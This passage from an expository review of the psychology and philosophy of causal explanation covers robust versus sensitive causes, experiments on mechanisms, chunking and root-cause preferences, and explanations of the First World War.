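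### Why length matters, and when it doesn't

If A can affect E only through B, then A's link to E survives a change in circumstances only if the links from A to B and from B to E both survive. B's effect on E depends only on the second link. In a chain with a single route, the far cause can therefore never be more robust than the near one, and it is usually less robust.

Suppose each link in a chain would survive 90% of the changes we consider plausible. If the links fail independently, a chain of five links would survive about 59% of the changes, and a chain of ten only 35%. But if the same changes break every link, a chain of any length would survive 90% of the plausible changes.

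Woodward denies that the length of a causal chain by itself makes a cause sensitive, partly because the number of steps depends on how much detail we include. We can say that a bullet killed a man, or that it damaged his heart, which stopped pumping blood, so that no oxygen reached his brain. The second description includes more steps, but the bullet is no more sensitive a cause of his death. A chain that really does have several steps can also be robust. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present, because lactose disables a protein that otherwise keeps the relevant genes switched off. The mechanism is indirect, but natural selection has made it reliable in the conditions the bacterium usually meets.

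Short chains can be sensitive too. If you don't send $10 to a famine charity, someone the money would have saved may die. But that person might also have lived if a corrupt dictator had stolen a little less aid, or if war had not disrupted the transport of food.

Two examples from genetics show how much the intermediate steps matter. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society where genes for red hair lower children's IQs because people mistreat red-haired children. Woodward compares this with a real mutation that leaves the brain's cortex abnormally small and causes severe intellectual disability. He expects nearly everyone to accept that the mutation is a genetic cause of low IQ, but to find the same claim about the genes for red hair misleading. Treating red-haired children decently would stop their genes from lowering their IQs, whereas no change in how people treat children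 with the mutation is likely to prevent its effect.

But a chain that passes through a child's surroundings need not be so fragile. A child with an inherited talent for music may seek out music and lessons and become more talented as a result. If one teacher moves away, the child will probably find another. Geneticists are more willing to count this kind of influence as part of a trait's heritability than the kind in Jencks's example, and Woodward thinks the difference in sensitivity explains why.

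### The biased teacher

Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, tested whether people's acceptance of a far cause depends on how it produces its effect. They asked 139 people in the UK to imagine they were scientists studying the grades of ten pupils in a physical education class. For some participants, the boys got high grades in athletics and the girls got low ones. For others, the sport was gymnastics and the girls did better. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's sex was "crucial" for the grade.

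They then learned why the grades differed. Half were told that boys were more muscular, or that girls were more agile. The other half were told that the teacher liked one sex better and gave higher grades to pupils he liked. A new table showed that muscularity, agility or the teacher's liking predicted the grades perfectly. Participants then rated the importance of sex again, and their ratings fell more if the explanation was the teacher's liking than if it was the pupils' bodies.

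Both versions had the same structure, in which a pupil's sex affected a mediator that determined the grade. Screening off does not explain the difference either. Nagel and Stephan asked some participants whether sex still made a difference to the grade among pupils with the same value of the mediator. In both versions, participants recognised that it did not. Participants also found the two explanations about equally plausible.

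Perhaps people treated the teacher's decision as the start of the chain, much as they trace a forest fire back to the person who lit it. To test this, Nagel and Stephan asked another 201 people to imagine a fairground swing with a red light that came on for heavy passengers, who then had to get off. One group learned that a scale in the swing controlled the light. A second learned that an operator switched it on when he judged a passenger too heavy to ride safely, and a third that he did so because he disliked heavy people and enjoyed embarrassing them. A fourth learned that a central computer had switched it on because of electrical faults, which had coincided with heavy passengers by chance.

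The safety-minded operator made no more difference than the scale to how crucial participants thought a passenger's weight was, so a human decision alone was not enough to displace the far cause. Ratings for weight fell further when the operator was prejudiced, by about as much as when the light had nothing to do with weight, even though weight did cause the prejudiced operator's reaction.

These effects were small. In both experiments, the overall test of whether the change in ratings depended on the mechanism was not statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.11), and the conclusions rest on more specific comparisons that Nagel and Stephan had planned. Participants also thought that weight was less closely connected with the prejudiced operator's reaction than with the scale's, although the tables were identical. This may explain part of the fall in ratings.

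The prejudiced operator and the biased teacher both behaved badly, so participants may have preferred to blame them. Nagel and Stephan suggested a more general explanation, that the link between a pupil's sex and the grade was sensitive. Almost any other teacher would have graded the class differently, but the boys would still have been more muscular.

### One fish and nine others

In *Explanations in Causal Chains*, Nagel and Stephan (2016) then tested sensitivity without any people in the chain. In the first experiment, 106 participants learned about an unfamiliar deep-sea fish by repeatedly intervening on an animated display. Whenever they activated A, it led to B, which led to the outcome, C. They rated A and B as equally crucial for C.

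Participants then saw this fish again, along with nine others of the same kind. In one condition, all the fish worked the same way. In the other, activating A did not start the chain in any of the nine new fish. Nagel and Stephan then asked again about A and B in the first fish.

Participants who had seen the chain fail elsewhere now rated A as less crucial in the first fish, even though A had never failed there. Their ratings of B did not drop. The change in A's ratings was also not explained by participants' estimates of how closely each cause was associated with the outcome, either in that fish or in the whole kind. Nagel and Stephan conclude that a good explanation must be "exportable" beyond the cases it describes.

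A second experiment, with 216 participants, replicated the finding with better-controlled materials about machines instead of fish. This is some of the best evidence that people care about sensitivity, because nobody in the story did anything wrong. But the chain broke at its first link, so participants had no reason to doubt the link from B to C. If B had sometimes occurred in the other fish without producing C, the theory predicts that participants would have rated both causes lower. The near cause is less likely to lose its rating only because it depends on fewer links.

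### Mistaking a discovered step for an added one

A far cause may seem weaker even when the newly discovered mechanism is perfectly stable. In seven experiments reported in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) gave people identical data about a cause and its effect. Some people then learned that the cause acted directly, and others learned that it acted through an intermediate part of a mechanism. Those who learned about the intermediate part judged the effect less probable given the cause. Stephan and colleagues call this the "paradox of knowing more".

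They explain this as a confusion between discovering a step and adding one. Suppose we know that half of the cars that miss a service overheat, and then learn that they overheat because their pumps fail. The pump failures were already part of how these cars overheated, so the figure is still one half. But someone might treat pump failure as an extra step that also has to happen. If they assumed that it happened only 80% of the time, they would lower the chance of overheating to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Lowering the estimate would be reasonable if an engineer had just inserted an unreliable relay between a switch and a lamp, but not if she had found the relay already there.

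Stephan and colleagues measured judgements of probability, and people can judge an effect less likely without judging its cause a worse explanation. Their finding also can't account for the results with the biased teacher, since everyone in that experiment learned about some mechanism. But their finding does mean that describing a mechanism to make an explanation more satisfying may also make the far cause seem weaker than it is.

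### Whichever infection arrives

A far cause can be more robust than a near one if it has several routes to the outcome. The malnourished patient described earlier died of one infection, but might well have died of another if she had escaped it. Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a child meets five infections in a year, and each has a 20% chance of killing her if she is malnourished but only a 2% chance if she is well fed. Her chance of dying during the year is then:

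- Malnourished: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%
- Malnourished, but fully protected from one infection: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%
- Well fed: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10%

If a malnourished girl has died of measles, her malnutrition made the disease much more dangerous. But malnutrition would have been almost as dangerous without measles, so an explanation that mentions only measles gives a poor idea of what could have saved her.

This advantage partly depends on describing the near cause narrowly. If we say she died of "an overwhelming infection", the description fits whichever infection killed her. Every route from malnutrition to death in this example passes through such an infection, so the near cause is now at least as robust as the far one. But it still does not explain why she died when better-fed children exposed to the same infections survived.

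Woodward thinks we value robust causes because they give us more control. He imagines a murderer choosing between a poison that works in most circumstances and one that works more reliably but only in special circumstances. If the murderer doesn't know the victim's diet or state of health, the first poison is the better choice. The same reasoning favours feeding the child over preparing for measles. In his later work on causal selection, Woodward treats robustness as one of several possible reasons people select the causes they do.

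### The outbreak of the First World War

Historians can explain a war by the particular events that led to it (an actual-sequence explanation) or by conditions that would probably have led to a similar war even without those events (a robust-process explanation). Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, credit this distinction to the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Kim Sterelny, also a philosopher, has developed it.

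An actual-sequence explanation of the First World War might begin in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, when Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car took a wrong turning and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot him. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, Russia mobilised, and Germany declared war on Russia and France. Britain joined after German troops invaded Belgium. A robust-process explanation would instead be that Europe's great powers had formed rival alliances, so many different crises could have drawn them all into war. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* notes that a historian might tell the story of the war's origins to show that it was inevitable, or to illustrate the danger of such alliances.

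If the robust-process explanation is right, the assassination resembles the measles, because another crisis would probably have started a similar war if the driver had kept to his route. We can't rerun 1914 to find out, but Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, identifies features that make history more or less robust. Processes that involve whole populations and work through stable institutions tend to be robust, while command-and-control institutions make events more contingent. A few monarchs, ministers and generals made the main decisions of July 1914. By Sterelny's criterion, this suggests that the outbreak of war was fragile, though the rivalry between the powers may have been robust.

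Both kinds of explanation may be correct because they explain somewhat different things. The alliances may explain why a general war broke out in Europe in the early twentieth century, but not why it began in the summer of 1914 with an attack on Serbia. Woodward makes a similar point about a thrown rock that shatters a bottle. The throw is a robust cause of the bottle's breaking, but a sensitive cause of the exact way it breaks, which a slight change in conditions would alter. But he declines to endorse Sterelny's distinction. He does not say why, though on his account sensitivity is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to divide explanations sharply into two kinds.

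An actual-sequence explanation can include distant causes. The shooting in Sarajevo was several steps away from Germany's declaration of war, and it may have been a very sensitive cause of it, which is part of what makes it interesting. The philosopher John Beatty argues that historical narratives are especially good at explaining outcomes that might not have happened, because they trace the points where events could have gone another way. Ereshefsky and Turner object that narratives can also explain highly predictable outcomes, such as the periods of instability that one theory predicts for every empire. Even if they are right, a historian can have good reason to mention a wrong turn because so much depended on it.

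### Exceptions to the rule

The experiments and examples support a rough rule that a far cause keeps its place in an explanation if it would still have led to the outcome had the intermediate steps, or the circumstances around them, been somewhat different. The far cause need not be better than the near one. In the experiments with fish and machines, people could rate both as crucial, and they had no reason to rate either lower when the chain was stable.

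The collapse of the Baltimore bridge is an exception. The misplaced label was a highly sensitive cause of the collapse, because if the wire had lost contact a little later, the *Dali* would have been past the bridge. The NTSB still traced the accident back to the label. The label was abnormal and easy to correct, and a loose wire could black out a ship anywhere. The label was therefore a much more robust cause of a blackout than of this disaster, and an agency trying to prevent the next accident has good reason to care about blackouts.

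People may also prefer a near cause when the far one is more robust. In the experiments on violent crimes, participants considered the attacker more of a cause of the death than the instigator was, even though they thought the instigator would probably have found another attacker.

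## Why naming a mechanism feels like enough

People may stop at a near cause because it explains how the outcome came about. Someone who hears that a soprano's high note broke a wine glass may wonder how a sound could do that, and the high frequency of the sound waves supplies an answer. In *Causal Mechanisms*, a review of the research, Johnson and Ahn (2017) conclude that people seem to be mainly concerned with finding a mechanism when they look for the cause of an event. There is fairly strong evidence that mechanisms satisfy people, but much less that the nearest mechanism satisfies them most.

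### What people ask about an accident

Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, asked people what they would need to know to find the cause of an event, such as John's car accident on Route 7. Someone looking for covariation, meaning which things tend to occur together, would ask whether other people also had accidents that night or whether something was special about John. Participants usually asked about possible mechanisms instead, such as whether John was drunk or his car had a mechanical problem. They also described mechanisms when they had to suggest causes themselves.

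Mechanisms imply covariation, since people who can't drive presumably have more accidents, but this doesn't seem to be the only reason they appeal to people. Ahn and colleagues tested this by having one group rate how much covariation was implied by statements such as "John does not know how to drive". A second group read either the original statement or a purely statistical one of matching strength, such as that John was much more likely than other people to have an accident. This group attributed the accident to John much more readily when they had read about the mechanism.

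People may doubt even a good experiment if they can't imagine a mechanism. In a trial that Johnson and Ahn mention, covering warts with duct tape removed 85% of them, while freezing removed 60%. The result is easier to believe once we learn the researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin and so provokes an immune response that clears the virus.

This doesn't show that people want the mechanism closest to the outcome. Drunkenness was one of the first things participants asked about, and it comes several steps before a crash. A drunk driver reacts too slowly, then drifts out of his lane, then hits something. If people wanted the last step before the crash, they would have asked whether John drifted out of his lane.

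People also don't always prefer mechanisms to statistics. In *Statistical and Mechanistic Information in Evaluating Causal Claims*, Johnson and Keil (2017) asked participants which kind of evidence would most help them decide whether a claim was true. For general claims, such as that eating polar bear liver makes people dizzy, participants chose statistics 55% of the time and a mechanism 37% of the time. For specific claims, such as that eating polar bear liver made Bill dizzy, they chose statistics 42% of the time and a mechanism 47%. In a second experiment, where participants knew that both the supposed cause and the effect had occurred, they chose statistics more often even for specific claims, by 48% to 41%.

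These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the participants had different tasks. Ahn and colleagues' participants were looking for an unknown cause of one accident, while Johnson and Keil's were checking a cause that someone else had proposed. The first task is closer to what we do when we explain something.

### Explaining an event and claiming a cause

We can be confident that one thing causes another and still feel that we have no explanation. Vasil and Lombrozo (2022), in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, illustrate this with the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis. In the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital, about 10% of women died of puerperal fever after giving birth, compared with less than 4% in the Second Clinic. Women begged to go to the Second Clinic, so they evidently believed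 the First was dangerous, but nobody knew why. Semmelweis discovered that doctors in the First Clinic, who performed autopsies as well as delivering babies, were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, unlike the midwives in the Second Clinic.

Vasil and Lombrozo tested whether mechanisms matter more for explanations than for causal claims by inventing surveys that linked unrelated things, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Tables showed how often the two occurred together. Some participants also read a mechanism, in which parents who see two very similar children every day become better at noticing small changes, including the first signs of a tsunami. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, either how strong the causal relationship was or how good an explanation it was that someone called AJ noticed the tsunami early "because AJ is raising twins".

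In the first experiment, the mechanism raised both kinds of rating, and the difference between the two increases could easily have been due to chance. But participants had first completed a long training session on reading data tables, which may have made them focus on the statistics. Vasil and Lombrozo ran another experiment with shorter training and 251 participants. This time, the mechanism raised ratings of explanations by 1.04 points and ratings of causal strength by only 0.44, a statistically reliable difference.

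Statistics still had a larger effect than mechanisms, even on explanations. When the tables showed a perfect association instead of almost none, the average rating of explanations rose from 2.8 to 5.7, and that of causal strength from 2.6 to 7.5. These results show that a mechanism alone is often not enough. They don't show that statistics generally matter more, because a more believable mechanism than the one about twins might have done better.

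Vasil and Lombrozo think explanations depend more on mechanisms because explaining is partly meant to guide us in new circumstances. Someone who knows only that the First Clinic is more dangerous can't tell whether moving its doctors to another building would help, while someone who knows about the doctors' dirty hands can see that it wouldn't, but that clean gloves would. In a later experiment, Vasil and Lombrozo found that mechanisms supported generalisation to quite different cases better than covariation did. This gives us a reason to want a mechanism we can use to work out what to change, which need not be the one nearest to the outcome. Germs were a nearer cause of the women's deaths than the doctors' dirty hands were, but the hospital could get its doctors to wash their hands.

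### Rival mechanisms

Accepting one mechanism can make people less interested in others. In a 1996 study that Johnson and Ahn describe, Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson asked why a woman named Kim had a traffic accident. People who accept that she crashed because she is near-sighted have to imagine that her eyesight is bad enough to cause an accident in normal conditions. They then think it less likely that a severe storm caused the crash.

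People respond differently when they judge both explanations at once. They can imagine that Kim is only slightly near-sighted and that the storm made it hard to see, so the two causes combine into one story. They may then rate the combination as more likely than either cause alone, although it can't be. Neither effect occurred when the explanations were purely statistical, such as Kim having more accidents than other people. The effects therefore seem to depend on people imagining how the accident happened.

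This may explain why people stop looking for *other* causes, but not why they would stop tracing a causal chain backwards. The storm competes with Kim's eyesight as an explanation. But suppose she was driving without her glasses because she had broken them that morning. The broken glasses explain why she couldn't see well, so they don't compete with her eyesight, and accepting the near cause gives us no reason to reject the far one.

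### Familiar chunks

People accept some distant causes much more readily than others, even when the causal chains are equally long. In *Causal networks or causal islands*, Johnson and Ahn (2015) described short chains of three events, A, B and C, and asked people whether A caused B, B caused C, and A caused C. They suspected that people store causal knowledge in separate chunks, each containing one familiar mechanism. If so, people should agree that A caused C when all three events belong to one chunk, but not when the chain spans two.

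The results supported this prediction. Participants agreed strongly with both links in all the examples below, but they accepted A as a cause of C only in the first two.

| A | B | C | Did A cause C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison exercises | She becomes thirsty | She drinks a bottle of water | Yes |
| Carl studies | He learns the material | He gets a perfect score | Yes |
| Ned eats very spicy food | He drinks a lot of water | He has to urinate | Much less agreement |
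| Brad drinks a glass of wine | He falls asleep | He has a dream | No |

People accepted Allison's exercise as a cause but rejected Ned's spicy food, though both are two steps from the outcome, so a dislike of distant causes alone can't explain the difference. Nor can effects weakening along an uncertain chain, because Johnson and Ahn made sure that the individual links were about equally strong in both kinds of chain. They also checked that the middle event screened off the first from the last in the chains where people denied that A caused C, which rules out another good reason for denying it.

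Johnson and Ahn's review describes an older experiment by Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner that found a similar inconsistency in how people reason about physics. Participants thought about a pan of water in a closed room and judged how a change in one quantity, such as air temperature, evaporation or air pressure, would affect another. They often said that one quantity changed a second and that the second changed a third, but that the first did not change the third. People mentally simulating the whole room should not have given such answers.

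Chunks may affect which explanations people find satisfying. A mechanic has probably seen many cars overheat after missing a service, and may think of the missed service, the failed pump and the overheating as a single chunk. For her, "you skipped the service" could be a complete explanation. The owner may know that skipped services lead to breakdowns and that broken pumps lead to overheating, but may never have connected the two. He might need to hear about the pump before accepting that the missed service caused the overheating. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is right, how far back an explanation can start depends on what the listener already knows.

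Nagel and Stephan point out that the experiments on the theory of chunks don't show what makes people store one chain as a single chunk and another as two. The theory also can't easily explain why participants in Nagel and Stephan's own experiments stopped thinking a pupil's sex was crucial once they learned about a biased teacher. The connection was new to them, so they would not have had a chunk for it. When people learn about an unfamiliar chain from data, they often infer that A causes C. Johnson and Ahn suggest that people rely on familiar stories when they have them and otherwise reason from the statistics or from general rules.

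### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often know less about a mechanism than they think. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as flush toilets, then to explain in detail how a device worked and rate their understanding again. According to Johnson and Ahn, the second ratings were sharply lower. Trying to explain the mechanism had shown people how little of it they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

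People also overestimate how well they understand natural processes such as the tides. They are better at judging knowledge that doesn't involve explaining causes, such as the capital of England, how to bake chocolate chip cookies or the plot of a film, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

One explanation is that people often store a placeholder for a mechanism, consisting of a few details and the belief that something fills in the rest. A car owner who hears that his coolant pump failed may feel that he understands why the engine overheated because he has a name for the part and trusts that it matters, even if he couldn't say where the coolant goes or what the pump does to it.

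Vasil and Lombrozo tested whether a placeholder is enough, that is, whether people like an explanation better when they know only that some mechanism exists. They told participants that a "multi-step pathway" connected raising twins with detecting tsunamis, without describing its steps. In an experiment with 480 people, this did not reliably improve ratings of the explanation. In a later experiment with 251 people, it raised ratings from 3.7 to 4.3, while a full mechanism raised them to 4.7. The difference between the vague and full mechanisms could have been chance. Because the two experiments gave different results on whether a vague mechanism helps at all, it would be premature to say that merely mentioning one satisfies people.

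The illusion of explanatory depth also isn't specific to near causes. People's understanding of how poverty causes illness could be just as shallow as their understanding of how a toilet flushes. The illusion can explain why people don't notice that an explanation is incomplete, whichever cause it stops at.

### More detail and more causes

Adding to an explanation often makes it more appealing, so a preference for short explanations doesn't seem to be why people stop at one mechanism. Psychologists showed people an invented newspaper report of a landslide and asked them to rate three explanations of it. One mentioned a steep slope, fine soil and sparse vegetation. Another gave exact figures, including a slope of 37 degrees and vegetation covering 13% of the hill. A third added irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil. People rated the vague first explanation lowest and the other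 two about equally, even though they knew that the extra facts in the third had little to do with the landslide.

The same psychologists then tried shorter explanations of 12 everyday events. In one story, Michael had an accident after drinking eight shots of vodka and three gin and tonics. On average, people rated explanations with such specifics 77 out of 100, compared with 67 for vaguer ones, such as that he had drunk an excessive amount of alcohol. This time they did penalise irrelevant details, such as the name of the bar, but only by about 7 points. So people preferred concrete detail more consistently than they tolerated irrelevant detail.

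A preference for detail is different from a preference for nearby causes, since describing a slope exactly doesn't make it a more immediate cause of a landslide. But someone who wants a more detailed explanation could easily end up with one about parts and processes close to the outcome, because these are often the easiest to describe exactly.

People also seem to like explanations with more causes. In another study, 235 people rated 24 explanations of historical, legal and social matters from "Explain Like I'm Five", an online forum where people ask for simple accounts of complicated subjects. The researchers drew a diagram of the causes in each explanation. The more separate starting causes an explanation had, the higher people rated it, with a correlation of 0.64. People also gave lower ratings to explanations they thought had gaps.

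This is evidence against the idea that people want one near cause and nothing else. But 24 explanations is a small sample, and better writers may also have thought of more causes. The participants also judged finished explanations, whereas someone answering a question in conversation has to think of the causes and put them into words. People might prefer to hear several causes but mention only one when they explain something themselves.

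### Single lines and webs

Johnson and Keil observe that people tend to think of a physical event as having one cause and a social event as having many. Earlier experiments compared physical events, such as a house burning down, with psychological events, such as a teacher becoming depressed. When asked to list causes, people gave an average of 2.5 for a physical event and 3.7 for a psychological one. The published article's abstract reverses this comparison, but all of the article's experiments found fewer causes for physical events.

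People also chose between two diagrams, one with a single line of causes leading to the event and the other with several causes converging on it. They chose the single line for 65% of physical events but only 39% of psychological ones. In a further experiment, people thought any one cause was more likely to bring about a physical event than a psychological one.

This could help to explain why people favour recent causes in purely physical chains, as Hilton and colleagues found. If a chain has only one line of causes and each step more or less guarantees the next, the last step may seem enough to explain how the outcome happened. But a single line also makes it easier to trace an event back to its beginning, so expecting one could equally lead people to favour a distant cause. The experiments asked people what the causes looked like and did not ask which one they would mention.

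The results also make it harder to explain why people stop looking for causes when they reach a deliberate act. People think decisions have many causes, so they can't be stopping because they think there are few. They may stop because, with so many causes, there is no obvious one to trace next. Hart and Honoré's view, that people treat a free and deliberate act as the end of the search, doesn't depend on how many causes the act has.

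### How near the mechanism has to be

Every mechanism contains smaller steps that we could also ask about. Johnson and Ahn give the example of Mary, who was talking on her phone and crashed into a truck. The mechanism is that she was distracted and didn't see a red light. We could ask how talking distracts a driver, and keep asking indefinitely. People evidently stop somewhere, but Johnson and Ahn list it as an open question what makes them stop where they do.

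Experiments on mechanisms mostly compare explanations that include a mechanism with ones that don't, so they don't show whether people would rather hear about a near mechanism or a far one. To test that, researchers would have to describe a whole chain, such as a skipped service that left a worn seal in place, a pump that failed and an engine that overheated. They could then offer people either the first half or the second half as the explanation, with equal detail in both.

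Knowing the mechanism can even make a distant cause more believable. People usually see a causal connection more easily between events that happen close together in time. But in experiments by the psychologist Marc Buehner and a colleague, participants believed that a hidden ball was rolling down a ramp between the cause and the effect. When they thought the ramp was shallow and the ball would roll slowly, they were more willing to see a causal connection after a long delay than after a short one. Similarly, most people accept that smoking causes cancers that appear decades later.

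Thinking about mechanisms may favour causes that are physically connected to the outcome, which are not always the nearest causes. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) describes a gunman who shoots at a target. A bodyguard rushes to block the bullet, but a bystander accidentally trips him, and the target dies. The death depended on both the gunman and the bystander, but only the gunman was physically connected to it, through the bullet. Lombrozo found that such connections affected people's causal judgements much more when they thought about events in terms of mechanisms than when they thought in terms of goals or functions. In this story, a preference for physical connection would favour the gunman, although the bystander acted later.

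People sometimes prefer a purpose to a mechanism. When young children had to choose why a rock was pointy, most said it was to keep animals from sitting on it, rather than because bits of stuff had piled up. Adults are more selective, but Lombrozo cites evidence that they retain a weaker form of the same preference. She also asked adults about an imaginary animal that turns blue from eating blueberries and whose blue feathers attract mates. They could explain the color by mentioning the blueberries, the mates or both. The blueberries are the mechanism, while the answer about mates, like Mayr's ultimate causes, addresses a different question.

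## When people look for root causes instead

Mentioning a far cause makes an explanation longer, but it can also make the explanation simpler. Suppose a car's coolant pump and brakes fail in the same week. We could treat these as separate failures, or say that both happened because the owner skipped a service. The second explanation names an extra cause, but it leaves only one cause unexplained instead of two. People seem to like such explanations, and they often prefer root causes when deciding what to fix. Both findings are evidence against the idea that people generally prefer near causes.

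### Two ways to count causes

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) distinguished two measures of an explanation's simplicity. An explanation has greater node simplicity when it names fewer causes, and greater root simplicity when it leaves fewer of those causes unexplained.

In Pacer and Lombrozo's example, Billy is tired and losing weight. Insomnia would explain the tiredness, and a poor appetite would explain the weight loss. Depression can cause both insomnia and a poor appetite, but each can also occur without it. Pacer and Lombrozo compare this with a heart attack caused by heart disease, which may or may not have resulted from metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that includes high blood pressure and obesity.

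| Explanation | Causes named | Causes left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Billy's depression caused his insomnia and poor appetite | 3 | 1 |
| Billy's insomnia and poor appetite arose separately | 2 | 2 |
| Metabolic syndrome caused the heart disease | 2 | 1 |
| The heart disease arose without metabolic syndrome | 1 | 1 |

Someone who wanted to name as few causes as possible would leave out both depression and metabolic syndrome. A preference for root simplicity, which means leaving as few causes as possible unexplained, would lead them to include the depression but give them no reason to prefer either explanation of the heart attack. Root simplicity therefore favours a far cause only when it accounts for more than one near cause.

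### Diagnosing aliens

To find out which measure people use, Pacer and Lombrozo asked participants to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet. Some learned that Hummel's disease could cause Tritchet's disease, which always caused two symptoms. Others learned that Hummel's could cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, and that the symptoms appeared only in aliens with both. In both versions, aliens could also get these diseases without having Hummel's. Participants then chose the most satisfying explanation of a patient's symptoms.

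When the diseases formed a simple chain, 44% of participants chose the explanation that included Hummel's, which could be chance. When Hummel's could account for two diseases, 83% chose the explanation that included it. People who wanted to name as few causes as possible would have left Hummel's out both times, while people who always wanted the most distant cause would have included it. The experiment had only 36 participants after exclusions, but the difference between the two versions was statistically reliable.

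Participants might have included Hummel's only because they thought an alien was unlikely to get two diseases by coincidence. In a second experiment, with 291 people, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed participants which diseases each of 120 randomly sampled aliens had. The number of aliens that fitted the explanation without Hummel's ranged from a third to three times the number that fitted the explanation with it.

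In the simple chain, people chose each explanation roughly in proportion to how often it was true. In the other version, they favoured Hummel's more than the data justified. When the explanation without Hummel's was twice as common, 69% still chose Hummel's, compared with the 33% expected if people had chosen in proportion to the data. Across all the versions with two nearer diseases, people chose as if they had assigned Hummel's a probability of about 0.69 before seeing any aliens.

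The data still influenced people's choices, but less than they should have. According to the equation that Pacer and Lombrozo fitted to those choices, the data would have had to favour the other explanation by almost five to one for people to be equally likely to choose either. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment tested no ratio above three to one.

In a fourth experiment, with 117 people, the data always favoured the explanation without Hummel's by two to one, but Hummel's led to the other two diseases more reliably in some conditions than in others. Of the aliens with Hummel's, 18 of 19 had both other diseases in one condition, 18 of 27 in another and 18 of 39 in the last. People chose Hummel's more often when the link was more reliable, but 53% chose it even when the link was weakest.

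Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a strong root cause is a compact way to store useful information, because someone who knows about it can predict several effects and perhaps prevent them all at once. Few of their participants gave simplicity as a reason (11% in the first experiment and under 2% in the fourth), and some of those who did used it to justify leaving Hummel's out.

These results don't show that people dislike explanations that stop at a near cause, because the shorter explanation stated that the patient did *not* have Hummel's disease. A mechanic who blames a failed pump, by contrast, isn't denying that the owner skipped a service. An explanation that leaves out the far cause can be true whether or not that cause occurred, so it is always at least as probable as one that includes it. Participants weren't offered an explanation like this, so they could show which account of the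 far cause they preferred, but not whether they would have mentioned it.

Pacer and Lombrozo also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks that they had read the instructions carefully. Looser exclusion rules gave very similar results, but the preference may still be weaker in people who pay less attention.

### Remembering the evidence

Choosing a root cause can also distort people's memory of the evidence. In the second experiment, participants estimated how many of the 120 aliens had had each combination of diseases. Those who had chosen Hummel's when the data did not support that choice tended to misremember the data as more favourable to it.

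Perhaps these people had misremembered the data first and chosen Hummel's as a result. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this in their third experiment by asking some of the 168 participants for estimates before they explained the symptoms, and others afterwards. When the data did not favour Hummel's, people who chose it showed a larger bias if they had explained first. Explaining therefore seems to have contributed to the error. If this also happens outside the laboratory, an investigator who settles early on a single root cause may later overestimate how much evidence there was for it.

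### Where people look for more detail

Where people look for information can also show what interests them. Czarnowski and Marsh (2021), in *Searching for the Cause*, gave 49 students pairs of causes and effects, such as ultraviolet radiation and sunburn, with three to five hidden steps between them. The students were told to imagine having to explain the connection to an expert, and could reveal as many steps as they wanted, one at a time.

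When students chose to reveal any steps, they started with the one nearest the root cause 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the length of the chain, and with the one nearest the effect only 5% to 15% of the time. Most then moved through the chain in order. In a second experiment, Czarnowski and Marsh told 48 students to reveal at least one step in each chain. The share of first choices nearest the root cause fell to between 50% and 56%, perhaps because some students who weren't interested picked a step at random.

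This is weaker evidence for an interest in root causes than it may appear. The steps were numbered from cause to effect, so students may just have read them in order. They also already knew the root cause and were finding out how it worked. Someone whose engine has overheated starts with the outcome and has to work backwards, and very few of the students searched in that direction.

In the first experiment, students looked for information about an average of only 5.3 of the 9 chains that Czarnowski and Marsh analysed, and 12% never looked at any. This fits the view that people are often content without a detailed mechanism, wherever in the chain it lies.

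### Choosing what to treat

According to research that Müller cites, many of the causal questions people ask are about what to do, and relatively few are about mechanisms. Several experiments have found that people who must choose where to intervene prefer the root cause.

In one set of experiments, psychologists described invented mental disorders in which one symptom led to a second, and the second to a third. For example, difficulty concentrating tended to cause social anxiety, which tended to cause fatigue. Students then rated how well a drug and a psychotherapy would treat each disorder, from 0 to 100. They favored the treatment that matched the first symptom. If that symptom was mainly biological and the second mainly psychological, they gave the drug 74 and the psychotherapy 58. If the first was psychological and the second biological, they gave the psychotherapy 76 and the drug about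 55. Students who did not know how the symptoms were connected rated the treatments about equally.

The students still tended to favour the treatment that matched the first symptom, even when the patient complained only of the last symptom and they had to judge how well each treatment would relieve it. The psychologists had described the last symptom as equally biological and psychological, so someone treating it directly would have had no reason to favour either treatment.

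The psychologists suspected that people would prefer to treat a root cause only while it was still active. A virus that remains in the body can keep producing symptoms, so it makes sense to attack the virus. But a skipped service has already done its damage by the time the engine overheats. The stranded driver needs a new pump, even if he accepts that the skipped service better explains why he is stranded.

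People's goals also affect which causes they choose. Another group of psychologists showed people causal chains from real and invented systems and asked where they would intervene. Those who wanted the best long-term solution chose causes further back in the chain than those who wanted the best short-term one. Later authors disagree about how much short-term goals change people's choices. Czarnowski and Marsh describe a switch to the immediate cause, but Müller reports no consistent switch.

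The same psychologists found that people were more likely to intervene on a root cause if it led to the outcome by two routes instead of one. Similarly, in the study of alien diseases, people favoured Hummel's, the more distant cause, when it accounted for two nearer diseases.

### Remedies for a horse's hoof

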